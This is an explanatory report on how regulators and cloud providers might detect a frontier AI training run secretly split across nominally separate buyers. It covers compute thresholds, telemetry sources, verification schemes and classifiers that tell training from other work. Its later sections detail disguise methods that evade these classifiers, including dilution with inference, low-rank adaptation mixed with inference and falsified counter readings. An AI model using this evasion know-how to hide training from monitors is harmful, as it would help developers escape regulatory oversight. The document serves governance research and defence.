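# Detecting Covert Aggregation of AI Compute from Network, Power and Scheduling Data

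## One training run behind several buyers

Covert aggregation of AI compute means using computing power bought by nominally separate buyers as one cluster, for one training run, without disclosing it. It matters because the European Union and California regulate AI models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer whose next model would fall under those rules could rent machines through ten companies that look unrelated. Each company would look like a mid-sized customer to its cloud provider, and nobody outside the developer would see one very large run.

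An outsider trying to detect a training run split among several buyers has to work from records of who rented which machines and when, how much electricity the machines drew, and how much data moved between them. Cloud providers already hold much of this information. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compared these providers to airlines and banks, which governments require to check identities, keep records and sometimes refuse service. They acknowledge a gap in the comparison, which is that some leading AI companies run their own data centres. A scheme for rented machines therefore also has to count what a company supplies to itself.

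### What a training run is, and how to measure one

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs without changing the weights.

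A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind used in training. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

A simple formula estimates the total. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the corrections, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, the figure that Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also use. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is then

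C = 6 × N × D.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, and for them N counts just the parameters that a token actually meets.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, on about 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP by the formula (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The example run therefore uses about one and a half times as much compute as Epoch estimates for GPT-5.

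Finishing a training run of that size in 100 days, which Seferis and Fist give as a typical length for a frontier run, would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years. These figures assume that each chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and that training uses 40% of that speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 30%, the number of chips rises to about 39,000, and at 50% it falls to about 23,000. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them, but the H100 remains a convenient unit because some proposed rules measure clusters in "H100-equivalents".

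Now divide the run equally among ten buyers. Each holds about 2,900 chips and accounts for about 10^25 FLOP.

### Why the chips have to talk to each other

Twenty-nine thousand chips can train one model only if they share their results. Developers spread the work across chips to train faster and because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, while the common version of the H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Storing the weights alone would take 25 chips, and training needs several times more memory for gradients and other values kept during the run. Developers divide the work in three ways and usually use all three at once.

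In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different portions of the text. At the end of each step, the groups average their corrections so all copies stay identical. The amount of data exchanged per copy is roughly the size of the model, which in the example means terabytes at every step.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's output, and the chips must combine these parts before the calculation can continue. This happens at every layer in every forward and backward pass, so tensor parallelism needs the fastest links.

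Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of a model to different chips, and each chip passes its intermediate results to the next. Seferis and Fist call this "model parallelism", a term that other writers also use for tensor parallelism. Later chips would sit idle while earlier ones worked, so developers split each batch of text into micro-batches that different chips can process at the same time.

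Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all chips finish a step and exchange updates before the next step begins, so one slow link delays the whole run. Developers therefore prefer to put their chips at one site. Rahman notes that links of 400 gigabits per second or more are standard within a site, and that one maintenance team can reach all the hardware. In low-communication training, distant groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange compressed updates only occasionally, which gives developers less reason to use a single site.

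The natural way to split a training run among several buyers is to give each one at least one full copy of the model. Tensor and pipeline parallelism need traffic within a step, whereas data-parallel groups can finish a step's work before they exchange anything. Seferis and Fist therefore imagine each account as one data-parallel worker in a larger run.

### Which thresholds apply

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold now in force. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the current text of *Article 51* at the AI Act Service Desk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and amend the threshold as technology changes. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since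 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the 10^25 threshold in place.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of such models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

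SB 53 could still change. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would itself apply only above 10^26 operations. In November 2026, one of its sponsors outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

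From October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order shaped much of the technical literature, and Seferis and Fist still cite it as though it were in force. Their reasoning still holds because SB 53 also uses the 10^26 figure.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Status, November 2026 | One buyer's tenth of the example run |
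|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 FLOP | In force | At the line |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | In force | Below |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological data) | Ended January 2025 | Below |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Above 10^26 operations | Bill, not law | Below |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025, as Rahman describes it | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Proposal | Above |

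The last column shows how much the result depends on which rule applies. Ten buyers easily bring each share under California's threshold. They are just too few for the European one, because each share before rounding is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly over the limit. A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would require more than a hundred buyers, each needing a plausible reason to exist.

Splitting the purchase does not make the run lawful, though. The European and Californian thresholds both apply to the model and count all the compute used to train it, whoever paid for the machines. A cloud provider meters individual accounts, and an account's bill does not show the total compute used to train the model. The authorities depend largely on the developer for that figure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies disclose their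 evidence and public bodies gain the power to check it. Such checking is still limited. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

SB 53 seems to account for this difficulty. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a given developer or model is covered.

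### Compute structuring

The broader term for this kind of avoidance is compute structuring, which means splitting or altering workloads so that each stays below a regulatory threshold or looks like something else. Seferis and Fist compare it to a practice in finance. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid the report split the money into several smaller deposits.

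The analogy is good but imperfect. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth $90,000 even if they never meet in one account, but the parts of a split training run are worth very little until somebody combines them, which requires moving weights or updates from one buyer's machines to another's. Covert aggregation therefore tends to leave a physical trace that a split deposit doesn't. Seferis and Fist worry about one exception, a model whose parts can train almost independently and merge at the end. They cite research on training the experts of a mixture-of-experts model in this way, though not near frontier scale.

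Seferis and Fist distinguish three forms of structuring. In the simplest, a developer breaks the run into consecutive jobs, each below the threshold, and each later job starts from the partly trained weights of the previous one. The developer can place these jobs with different accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economical option because it changes the logistics but hardly affects the technical work.

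If ten buyers take turns on the example run with 2,900 chips each, it lasts 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. Seferis and Fist assume that no developer will accept more than about 18 months, since the rest of the field moves on in the meantime. For the run to finish in 100 days, each buyer in turn must rent all 29,000 chips for ten days. Each buyer still uses only 10^25 FLOP, but briefly rents a cluster that few customers could need.

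The jobs can also run in parallel and share updates as they go. The ten buyers then hold 2,900 chips each for the full 100 days, so no single account looks extraordinary. Each buyer pays for 290,000 chip-days, as in the consecutive version, but the clusters have to communicate more. Consecutive jobs hand over the weights nine times in the whole run, while ordinary synchronous training across the ten clusters would need an exchange at every step.

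The remaining form is disguise, in which a developer makes training look like some other activity, for instance by adding artificial internet traffic so that the job resembles inference, or by imitating the patterns of a weather or physics simulation. Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can add false activity to a training job but cannot remove the computation and data movement that training needs, so a detector that looks for minimum levels of these will still find them.

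That argument is persuasive for one complete run on one cluster. It is weaker when several forms occur together, because splitting a run reduces the activity visible in any one account and so leaves less to disguise. It also rests on a list of assumptions about what providers can measure and share, and Seferis and Fist report no trial of their method on real workloads.

Covert aggregation requires at least two nominal buyers whose compute goes to the same training run. It overlaps with compute structuring, but the two are not the same. A developer that splits a run into consecutive jobs under its own name is structuring but not aggregating, because there is only one buyer. The same is true of a single customer that disguises training as climate modeling.

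### Four questions for a detector

A provider or regulator looking at the ten accounts has four questions to answer, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

A cluster of 2,900 busy chips might be training a model, serving one to the public or simulating the atmosphere. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference using information they mostly have already, without reading the customer's code or data. They also list resistance to deliberate evasion among the problems still to solve. Most published experiments address whether a workload is training, but success at this is easy to overrate because it doesn't show whether several accounts are part of the same run. If a provider classified all ten accounts correctly, it would find ten training jobs of 10^25 FLOP, just as it would if ten unrelated companies were each training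 their own model.

Distinguishing the ten unrelated companies from the single hidden run requires evidence that the jobs belong together. That evidence has to come from relations between accounts, such as data passing between them, synchronized training steps, or one job beginning where another stopped. Identifying one member of the group does not reveal the rest. Rahman points out that a regulator who finds one of many small sites scattered across the internet might still be unable to prove that it is part of a larger operation.

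Billing records give an upper limit on the total compute used. If 2,900 chips ran at full speed for 100 days, they would perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what the example buyer actually achieves at 40% utilization. Four such accounts would reach 10^26 FLOP by this measure but would have performed less than half of that. A provider that relies on upper limits will therefore raise many false alarms, and it needs to measure how hard the chips worked to get a better estimate. Someone must also decide which jobs belong in the total. Adding up unrelated jobs produces a large total without any violation, and leaving out an account at a second provider can bring a real violation below the threshold.

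Ownership doesn't always show whether companies are training the same model. A parent company may have ten subsidiaries that each train a separate small model, while ten firms with no visible tie may be working on one model for a client that none of them has named. SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The act adds up affiliates' revenue when deciding who counts as a large developer, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use, with no instruction to add up affiliates' compute.

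A regulator would therefore have to show that the ten buyers were acting for one developer. The usual way to do this is through know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. These checks are still needed alongside technical analysis, because even the detection algorithm that Seferis and Fist propose starts from one customer's jobs, so someone must first have worked out that the ten names belong to one customer.

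## Choosing where to measure and which readings to trust

Suppose all ten buyers in the example rent from the same cloud company. That company knows which chips each buyer holds and for how long, pays for the electricity, and runs the switches that carry the data. If each buyer rents from a different company instead, each company sees only one buyer's activity. If the developer owns the data centre, only the developer, whom the regulator wants to check, has a full view.

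### Six places to take a reading

A data centre holds racks of servers, each with several AI chips. Switches pass data between the servers. A program called the scheduler assigns jobs to machines and logs what ran where. The chips contain counters, small circuits that tally events such as operations performed or bytes moved.

| Measuring point | Who can read it | How often it reports | What it reveals | Who could falsify it | What it exposes about the customer |
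|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation records | Cloud provider | By the second to the hour for on-demand machines, by the day to the month for reserved ones | Number and type of chips, hours held | The provider; customers can fake names but hardly hours | Identity, spending, size of its projects |
| On-chip counters | Whoever runs the server's software | Whenever monitoring software polls them | Operations, memory traffic, how busy the chip is | Anyone who controls the firmware or monitoring software | Structure of the workload, possibly hints about its data |
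| Current probe on a chip's supply cable | Whoever may open the server | Continuously | One chip's power draw | Anyone with physical access | Rhythm and intensity of the work |
| Facility meter | Whoever controls the meter | Many times a second to once in several minutes, depending on the meter | Combined draw of a rack, row or building | An operator with an unmetered supply | Little, if several customers share the meter |
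| Network switches | Cloud provider | Continuous counts, usually summarized at intervals | Which machines exchange data, how much and when | The provider | Whom it works with |
| Scheduler logs | Whoever runs the scheduler | Each time a job starts, stops or moves | Timing and size of jobs | Whoever runs the scheduler | Working pattern and plans |

A customer who can't edit a record may still be able to mislead its readers by running the job differently. Heim and colleagues judge it "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter the hardware and hours on a bill. They think customers could distort power and network readings, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. On a run costing tens of millions of dollars, that loss might deter a developer.

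An instrument must also report often enough to detect the rhythm of training. Synchronous training alternates between computing and communicating, often about once a second, a rhythm called the iteration cadence. Detecting a one-second rhythm takes more than two readings a second. A meter that averages over a minute records the energy used but smooths out the rhythm, and an hourly bill shows little beyond when a customer started and stopped. Meter readings and bills are the hardest records for customers to falsify, but they are also among the least detailed.

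### What cloud providers already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. Their account is more than two years old but is still an important source. Ansari (2026) relies on it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* when he rates billing and allocation records as ready for use.

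At the time, providers collected customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, much of which a customer could fake. They also recorded the hardware and hours they billed for. For maintenance, they tracked power consumption and the traffic between servers. Some also measured how busy each chip's cores and memory were. By design, they could not normally keep or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings.

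Some of the best evidence of training was therefore missing. Training has to change the weights in memory, and a developer could hardly avoid that without badly slowing the run, but Heim and colleagues say that providers had no way to observe it. Counters that separate operations by numerical precision would also help, because AI work usually uses fewer digits per number than scientific simulation. Tracking a single customer this closely would be unusual, and a provider would need to explain it clearly in its terms of service.

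Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they control all the software, so the provider has difficulty reading the on-chip counters. The provider still has the bill and controls the network. Large AI customers commonly rent whole servers, so a buyer with 2,900 chips would not look odd for doing so.

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them steadily busy, communicate in regular patterns, and exchange little data with outside networks. A split run may lack the first and last of these features, since each buyer holds far fewer chips and must exchange updates outside its own account. A provider that searched for all four features could miss all ten buyers.

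They also had reservations about the classifiers that other researchers had trained on such data, even though some scored around 95% in tests. The researchers had mostly run the example jobs themselves, so the software and datasets probably varied less than what a real provider would see, and the jobs covered few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of innocent jobs, a provider that checked 1,000 innocent jobs would report 50 of them.

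New hardware and training methods also change the patterns, so a provider would have to keep updating its classifier. Heim and colleagues suggest using the classifier as one part of a longer check. The provider would list the configurations that can train a frontier model efficiently, verify the identity of anyone who rents one, and ask what the machines are for. It would then compare the customer's answer with the readings and follow up where the classifier was unsure.

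One of their recommendations, that providers record the speed of computation as well as the total, applies directly to splitting. When the ten buyers take turns, each works at about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. That is fast enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a provider could flag a buyer on speed alone. When the buyers work in parallel, each runs at a tenth of that speed, and neither its speed nor its total stands out.

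### One provider, a pool of providers, or an outsider

The four questions from the previous section look different to each observer.

| Observer | Is the job training? | Do the jobs form one run? | How much compute did the run use? | Who is behind the buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud provider | Probably, if the customer isn't disguising it | Possibly, for accounts on its own network | A fair estimate for its own accounts | Only as far as its identity checks reach |
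| Body that pools providers' reports | As well as the providers can tell | Possibly, by matching transfers and timing | The sum, once it has linked the jobs | Better, by comparing owners and payments |
| Outside verifier who distrusts the operator | Yes in principle, with trusted sensors and re-run samples | Possibly, if it can check the declared training history | An estimate with a margin of error | Mainly through staff, documents and intelligence |

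A single provider has the best chance of detecting covert aggregation when all ten accounts are on its own network. Heim and colleagues call it relatively straightforward to detect a run spread over one provider's data centres, because the provider can see all of them. It can do this without knowing what the machines are doing. Traffic between two servers suggests that they are working on the same job, and if there is no network route between them, they probably aren't.

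A provider cannot see beyond the edge of its network. It can see data leaving for an outside address without knowing that a second cluster there is training the same model.

A body that pooled providers' records could match traffic leaving one provider with traffic arriving at another. Heim and colleagues call for a secure way for providers to exchange such information, with standard reporting to make the records comparable. They don't describe a working system, and they warn that sharing customer details could raise antitrust problems.

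Detecting a training run split among providers may be manageable, because few companies can supply enough compute. If regulators set a threshold slightly above today's models, and each new generation needs about ten times as much compute, a developer would have to divide the next run among more than ten providers to stay under the threshold at each. But a developer can also open several accounts with the same provider, so the shortage of providers helps only if each one has already worked out which of its customers belong together.

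Neither observer helps much when the developer runs its own data centre. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspection or whistleblower schemes for these cases. The literature on treaties starts from a similar problem, in which the operator is a government.

### Checking an operator who may be lying

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification that one state could use to check another's large AI projects. A verifier could rely on security features inside the chips, attach devices that copy some of the data passing between machines, or install sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. It could also run whistleblower programmes, interview staff, or use national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues intend each layer to work on its own, so that a cheat who defeats one must still defeat the others. Their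 working paper draws on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They expect that operators could circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done.

The sensors would support compute accounting, in which the operator declares what its chips did. The verifier re-runs random samples of the declared work to see whether the results match, then compares the declared total with an estimate from the power readings. If these checks account for almost every chip-hour, too few remain for a large secret run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar combination of special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust to analyse the results.

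The margin of error can be large. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly get around 50% of a chip's theoretical speed in training. Suppose one of the ten buyers reaches 50% but declares 30%. Over 100 days, its 2,900 chips would perform about 5 × 10^24 undeclared FLOP, half of its intended share of the run. A verifier can guard against this by assuming everyone runs efficiently, but then an honest operator with slow software can't account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help.

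More precise power readings would narrow the gap but would be harder to obtain. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, though the verifier must then subtract the electricity used by cooling and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip separately may mean redesigning the server and installing thousands of sensors. The verifier would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

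Even perfect accounts at each site could miss covert aggregation, since all ten buyers could declare their chip-hours truthfully. Re-running samples of the training could expose the link. A verifier takes two saved copies of a model from different points in training, repeats the work between them using the declared data, and checks whether the resulting weights match the later copy. If the buyers train in parallel, each buyer's weights also reflect updates from the other nine, so the buyer's own data would not reproduce them. If they train consecutively, nine of the ten jobs start from partly trained weights. Those jobs would fail a test that Baker and colleagues list, which requires a verifiably random starting point, unless the buyer declared where the weights came from. This is an inference from how the checks work, and researchers have tested them only in limited experiments. A dishonest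 operator might also submit code that loads prepared answers instead of training.

Copying network traffic has practical limits. Baker and colleagues give a rate of 100 gigabytes per second for links between servers. At that rate, a device copying the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Links between chips carry roughly ten times as much and often use proprietary designs. Encryption can also make the copied contents useless unless the operator shares the keys. Even without the contents, the amount and timing of traffic may be enough to link accounts.

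Coverage of small sites matters as much as sensor quality. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips used for several months. Each of the ten buyers just about reaches that scale, but a hundred buyers with 290 chips each would fall below it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so verifiers may have to watch fairly small data centres. Because they assume a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, they also doubt that power readings alone would identify what the chips are doing.

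They find restricting the links more promising. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else, fast enough to send out text but too slow to exchange training updates efficiently. This would make it harder to combine accounts, whoever the buyers were. It would also hinder honest customers who need a large cluster, so a regulator would have to decide who gets an exemption.

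Employees may know things that sensors can't measure. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and finance, procurement and legal staff may know about undeclared computing capacity. Somebody has to set up ten buyers and pay their bills. A developer could hide the purpose from these employees or rely on their loyalty, and Baker and colleagues don't claim to know how often whistleblower programmes would succeed.

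### When a chip's own readings count as evidence

Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for metering but the least secure against cheating, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. A provider might reasonably trust them on its own servers, but a treaty verifier has no reason to trust them on servers the other side controls.

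Such a reading could count as evidence only if nobody could reset the counter or make it skip operations. The verifier would also need to know which program reads the counter. Secure boot addresses this by letting a chip start only with approved system software. The chip would then sign each report with a secret key stored in its hardware, so changing the report in transit would break the signature. But an attacker who extracted the key could sign false reports.

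An operator might withhold an inconvenient report. Baker and colleagues discuss an on-chip counter that can only increase. If the chip used such a counter to number its reports, a missing number would show that a report was missing.

Parts of this already exist. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on data that the machine's owner can't read and then sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to evaluate AI models confidentially, but the pilot did not meter training.

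Security is the weak point. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers often can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari compares two sturdier designs that engineers have proposed. One scatters up to 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but an attacker could reach them anywhere on its surface. The other, FlexHEG, places a separate processor beside the AI chip inside a protective enclosure, where it monitors everything going in and out. The enclosure is easier to protect, but the design depends entirely on that one processor,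 and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

Such hardware is not yet available to a regulator investigating a split run today. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The estimates are compatible because adding an enclosure to existing chips avoids the wait for a new generation.

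Ansari argues for tamper-evident devices, which show visible signs of interference, together with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An operator could still open a device but would risk discovery at the next inspection, so verifiers may not need hardware that nobody can break into.

Counting operations also doesn't show whose chips are working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips so that a verifier could confirm which ones form a cluster, and possibly limit its size. The report came out of a workshop and leaves many engineering questions open. The encryption would probably work best on the fast links within one buyer's cluster. If the ten buyers exchanged updates over ordinary networks, a verifier could confirm the 2,900 chips in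 one cluster and learn nothing about the other nine.

### What the readings give away

Telemetry can reveal sensitive information even though it does not read code or data. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data. Records of chip use could also show a competitor when a company was preparing a new model and how large it might be. This is a problem for a scheme that pools records across cloud providers. Some of the largest providers build AI models or have close ties to companies that do, so they would be a poor choice to hold one another's customer records.

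Baker and colleagues propose several protections for operators. Inspectors could read the sensors on site under the owner's supervision, as they do in nuclear inspections, and the owner could take apart a random sample to check for spying equipment. The sensors would have no internet connection. If a verifier had to examine code or data, the analysis could run on a closed system that released only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".

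Privacy law also imposes limits. A provider that collected personal data for billing may need a separate legal basis for using it to search for hidden training runs. Sending European customers' records to American authorities would revive a long dispute over data transfers.

Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators summary figures on request and keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation requires them. This works well enough for measuring one customer's total compute. It makes finding a connection between ten accounts harder, because someone must compare many customers' detailed records before there is any particular reason to suspect them.

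## Telling training from other work on one machine

A provider that plans to compare customers' records can narrow the search by excluding those who aren't training a model. To do that, it has to recognise training from the readings of a single chip or server. Four papers from 2026 report experiments on this problem, and three of them also report tests of ways to disguise training.

### Why training leaves a trace

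Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic, and an optimiser update that changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that a developer can't remove this extra energy use without also removing the learning. The difference is hard to use for detection because a power meter doesn't count tokens. A chip that processes three times as many tokens in inference can draw as much power as one that is training. In tests described in their appendix, they ran 286 deliberately difficult cases on an H100, none of them training, and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 cases, or 35%,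 the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

The optimiser update is the most recognisable moment in training. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip draws less power than during the passes before and after it (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). This dip in power recurs at every training step, and inference has no equivalent dip.

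Memory use can also help distinguish training from other work. Training stores extra values that fill the memory early in a job, and then memory use levels off. Rahman and Tajdari measure how much memory use rises in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to settle.

### Nine counters, read once a second

Researchers were identifying computing jobs from such readings before any government set a compute threshold. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) used power draw to identify jobs on supercomputers. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released 3,430 labelled jobs and sorted them into 26 types of neural network, using about a minute of chip power, memory and temperature readings from each. The best classifier was right 93% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as evidence that classifiers can tell AI from other computing,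 but every job in it was AI training. The result is arguably more worrying for customers, since such a short set of readings was usually enough to tell which kind of network someone was training. Nobody in either study tried to hide the work.

Rahman and Tajdari set out to test this. They read nine counters once a second through Nvidia's standard management software. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the chip and its server. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work, and it doesn't reveal code, weights or data.

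The 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Training accounted for 867 runs, 421 of which were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The number of distinct workloads is unclear, because different parts of the paper imply 149, 152 or 162, but the run counts add up to the total.

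The researchers cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and summarised each window in 166 numbers, such as average power, how much it varied, and whether it followed a repeating pattern. They then classified the windows with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (400 in this case), each built from a random part of the data. They used all the windows from a given run either to fit the classifier or to test it, so the test measured performance on runs not used for fitting.

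The classifier labelled 98.2% of half-minute windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Shortening the window to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline without disguises, but they come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 runs in the whole study were undisguised. At least 413 of the test runs must therefore have been disguised, and the classifier had probably learned from other examples of the same disguises. The 3.06% is the false-positive rate for a single window, so a provider would need to combine many windows before acting on the result.

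Cloud providers regularly install new types of chip, so a classifier needs to work on types it wasn't fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving out each of nine types in turn, fitting the classifier to the other eight and trying it on the one left out. It scored 100% on eight of the nine. For the ninth, the B200, the paper reports 99.4% in the text and 99.8% in a table. Variety in the data seems to matter a great deal, because classifiers fitted to one consumer chip often got fewer than half the windows right on data-centre chips.

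### How well the counters work against disguises

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds, in each of which they designed new disguises that exploited weaknesses in the current classifier and then refitted it with examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise, they left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier to all the others, and tested it on the missing one.

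| General type of disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected when only this family was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering or varying the chip's activity | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating or alternating with non-AI work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods, including idle time | 19–100% | 98–100% |
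| Spreading the work over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The middle column shows the risk of relying on a classifier fitted only to honest customers, which detected nothing against one simple family. Refitting helped a great deal, and once the classifier had been fitted to examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Across the 18 families designed without inside knowledge, it detected an average of 95.2% when it had not been fitted to the family being tested. Including the other two families lowers the average to 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this average, but that is the accuracy over the whole collection of runs.

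The hardest case, at 43%, mixed a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The developer in this round also knew how the previous classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to stealing the classifier from a regulator. They have released their own classifier to the public so that others can attack it. This is good for research, but a regulator that used the released version unchanged would be in the same scenario from the start.

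For large training runs, the results on several chips matter more than the LoRA result. Four families spread the work over as many as eight chips in one server, and the classifier detected between 99.6% and 100% of it even when the family was new. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the chips' need to communicate makes these runs detectable, and say that the classifier learned to recognise traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. The classifier they describe can't literally have done so, because none of its nine counters measures NVLink. The only traffic in its list of features is PCIe traffic, and elsewhere they say that a future monitor could add NVLink readings. Perhaps the classifier picked up indirect effects, such as a fall in power while the chips wait for one another. The detection rates still stand, but the explanation for them needs checking.

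Eight chips is also far fewer than the 2,900 each buyer has in the example run, which would fill more than 360 such servers. Training across servers uses different network equipment, and Rahman and Tajdari expect such training to remain distinctive but haven't tested this. They also didn't test disguises that rewrite the low-level programs running on the chip, or chips from companies other than Nvidia.

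They argue that disguise would cost too much at frontier scale, but they don't measure how much any disguise slows training. A rough calculation supports them for the most heavily diluted jobs, in which inference outweighed training by twenty to one. If that ratio refers to batches of equal size, and a training batch takes three times the arithmetic of an inference batch, training made up 3/23, or about 13%, of the chip's work. A developer would then need nearly eight times as many chip-hours to finish the same run.

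Power measurements outside the chip also exposed some disguises. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its total power draw with the chip's own reading. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. For four families of disguise, it drew 180 to 230 watts, because hiding the training kept the main processor busy. A developer could probably fix this, but would then have to disguise the training in both the chip's reading and the smart plug's.

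### When the counters may be false

All of these results depend on the counters being accurate, which a treaty verifier can't take for granted. Rahman acknowledges on the Manifund project page *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* that an evader could insert false readings, and plans to repeat the work with physical sensors.

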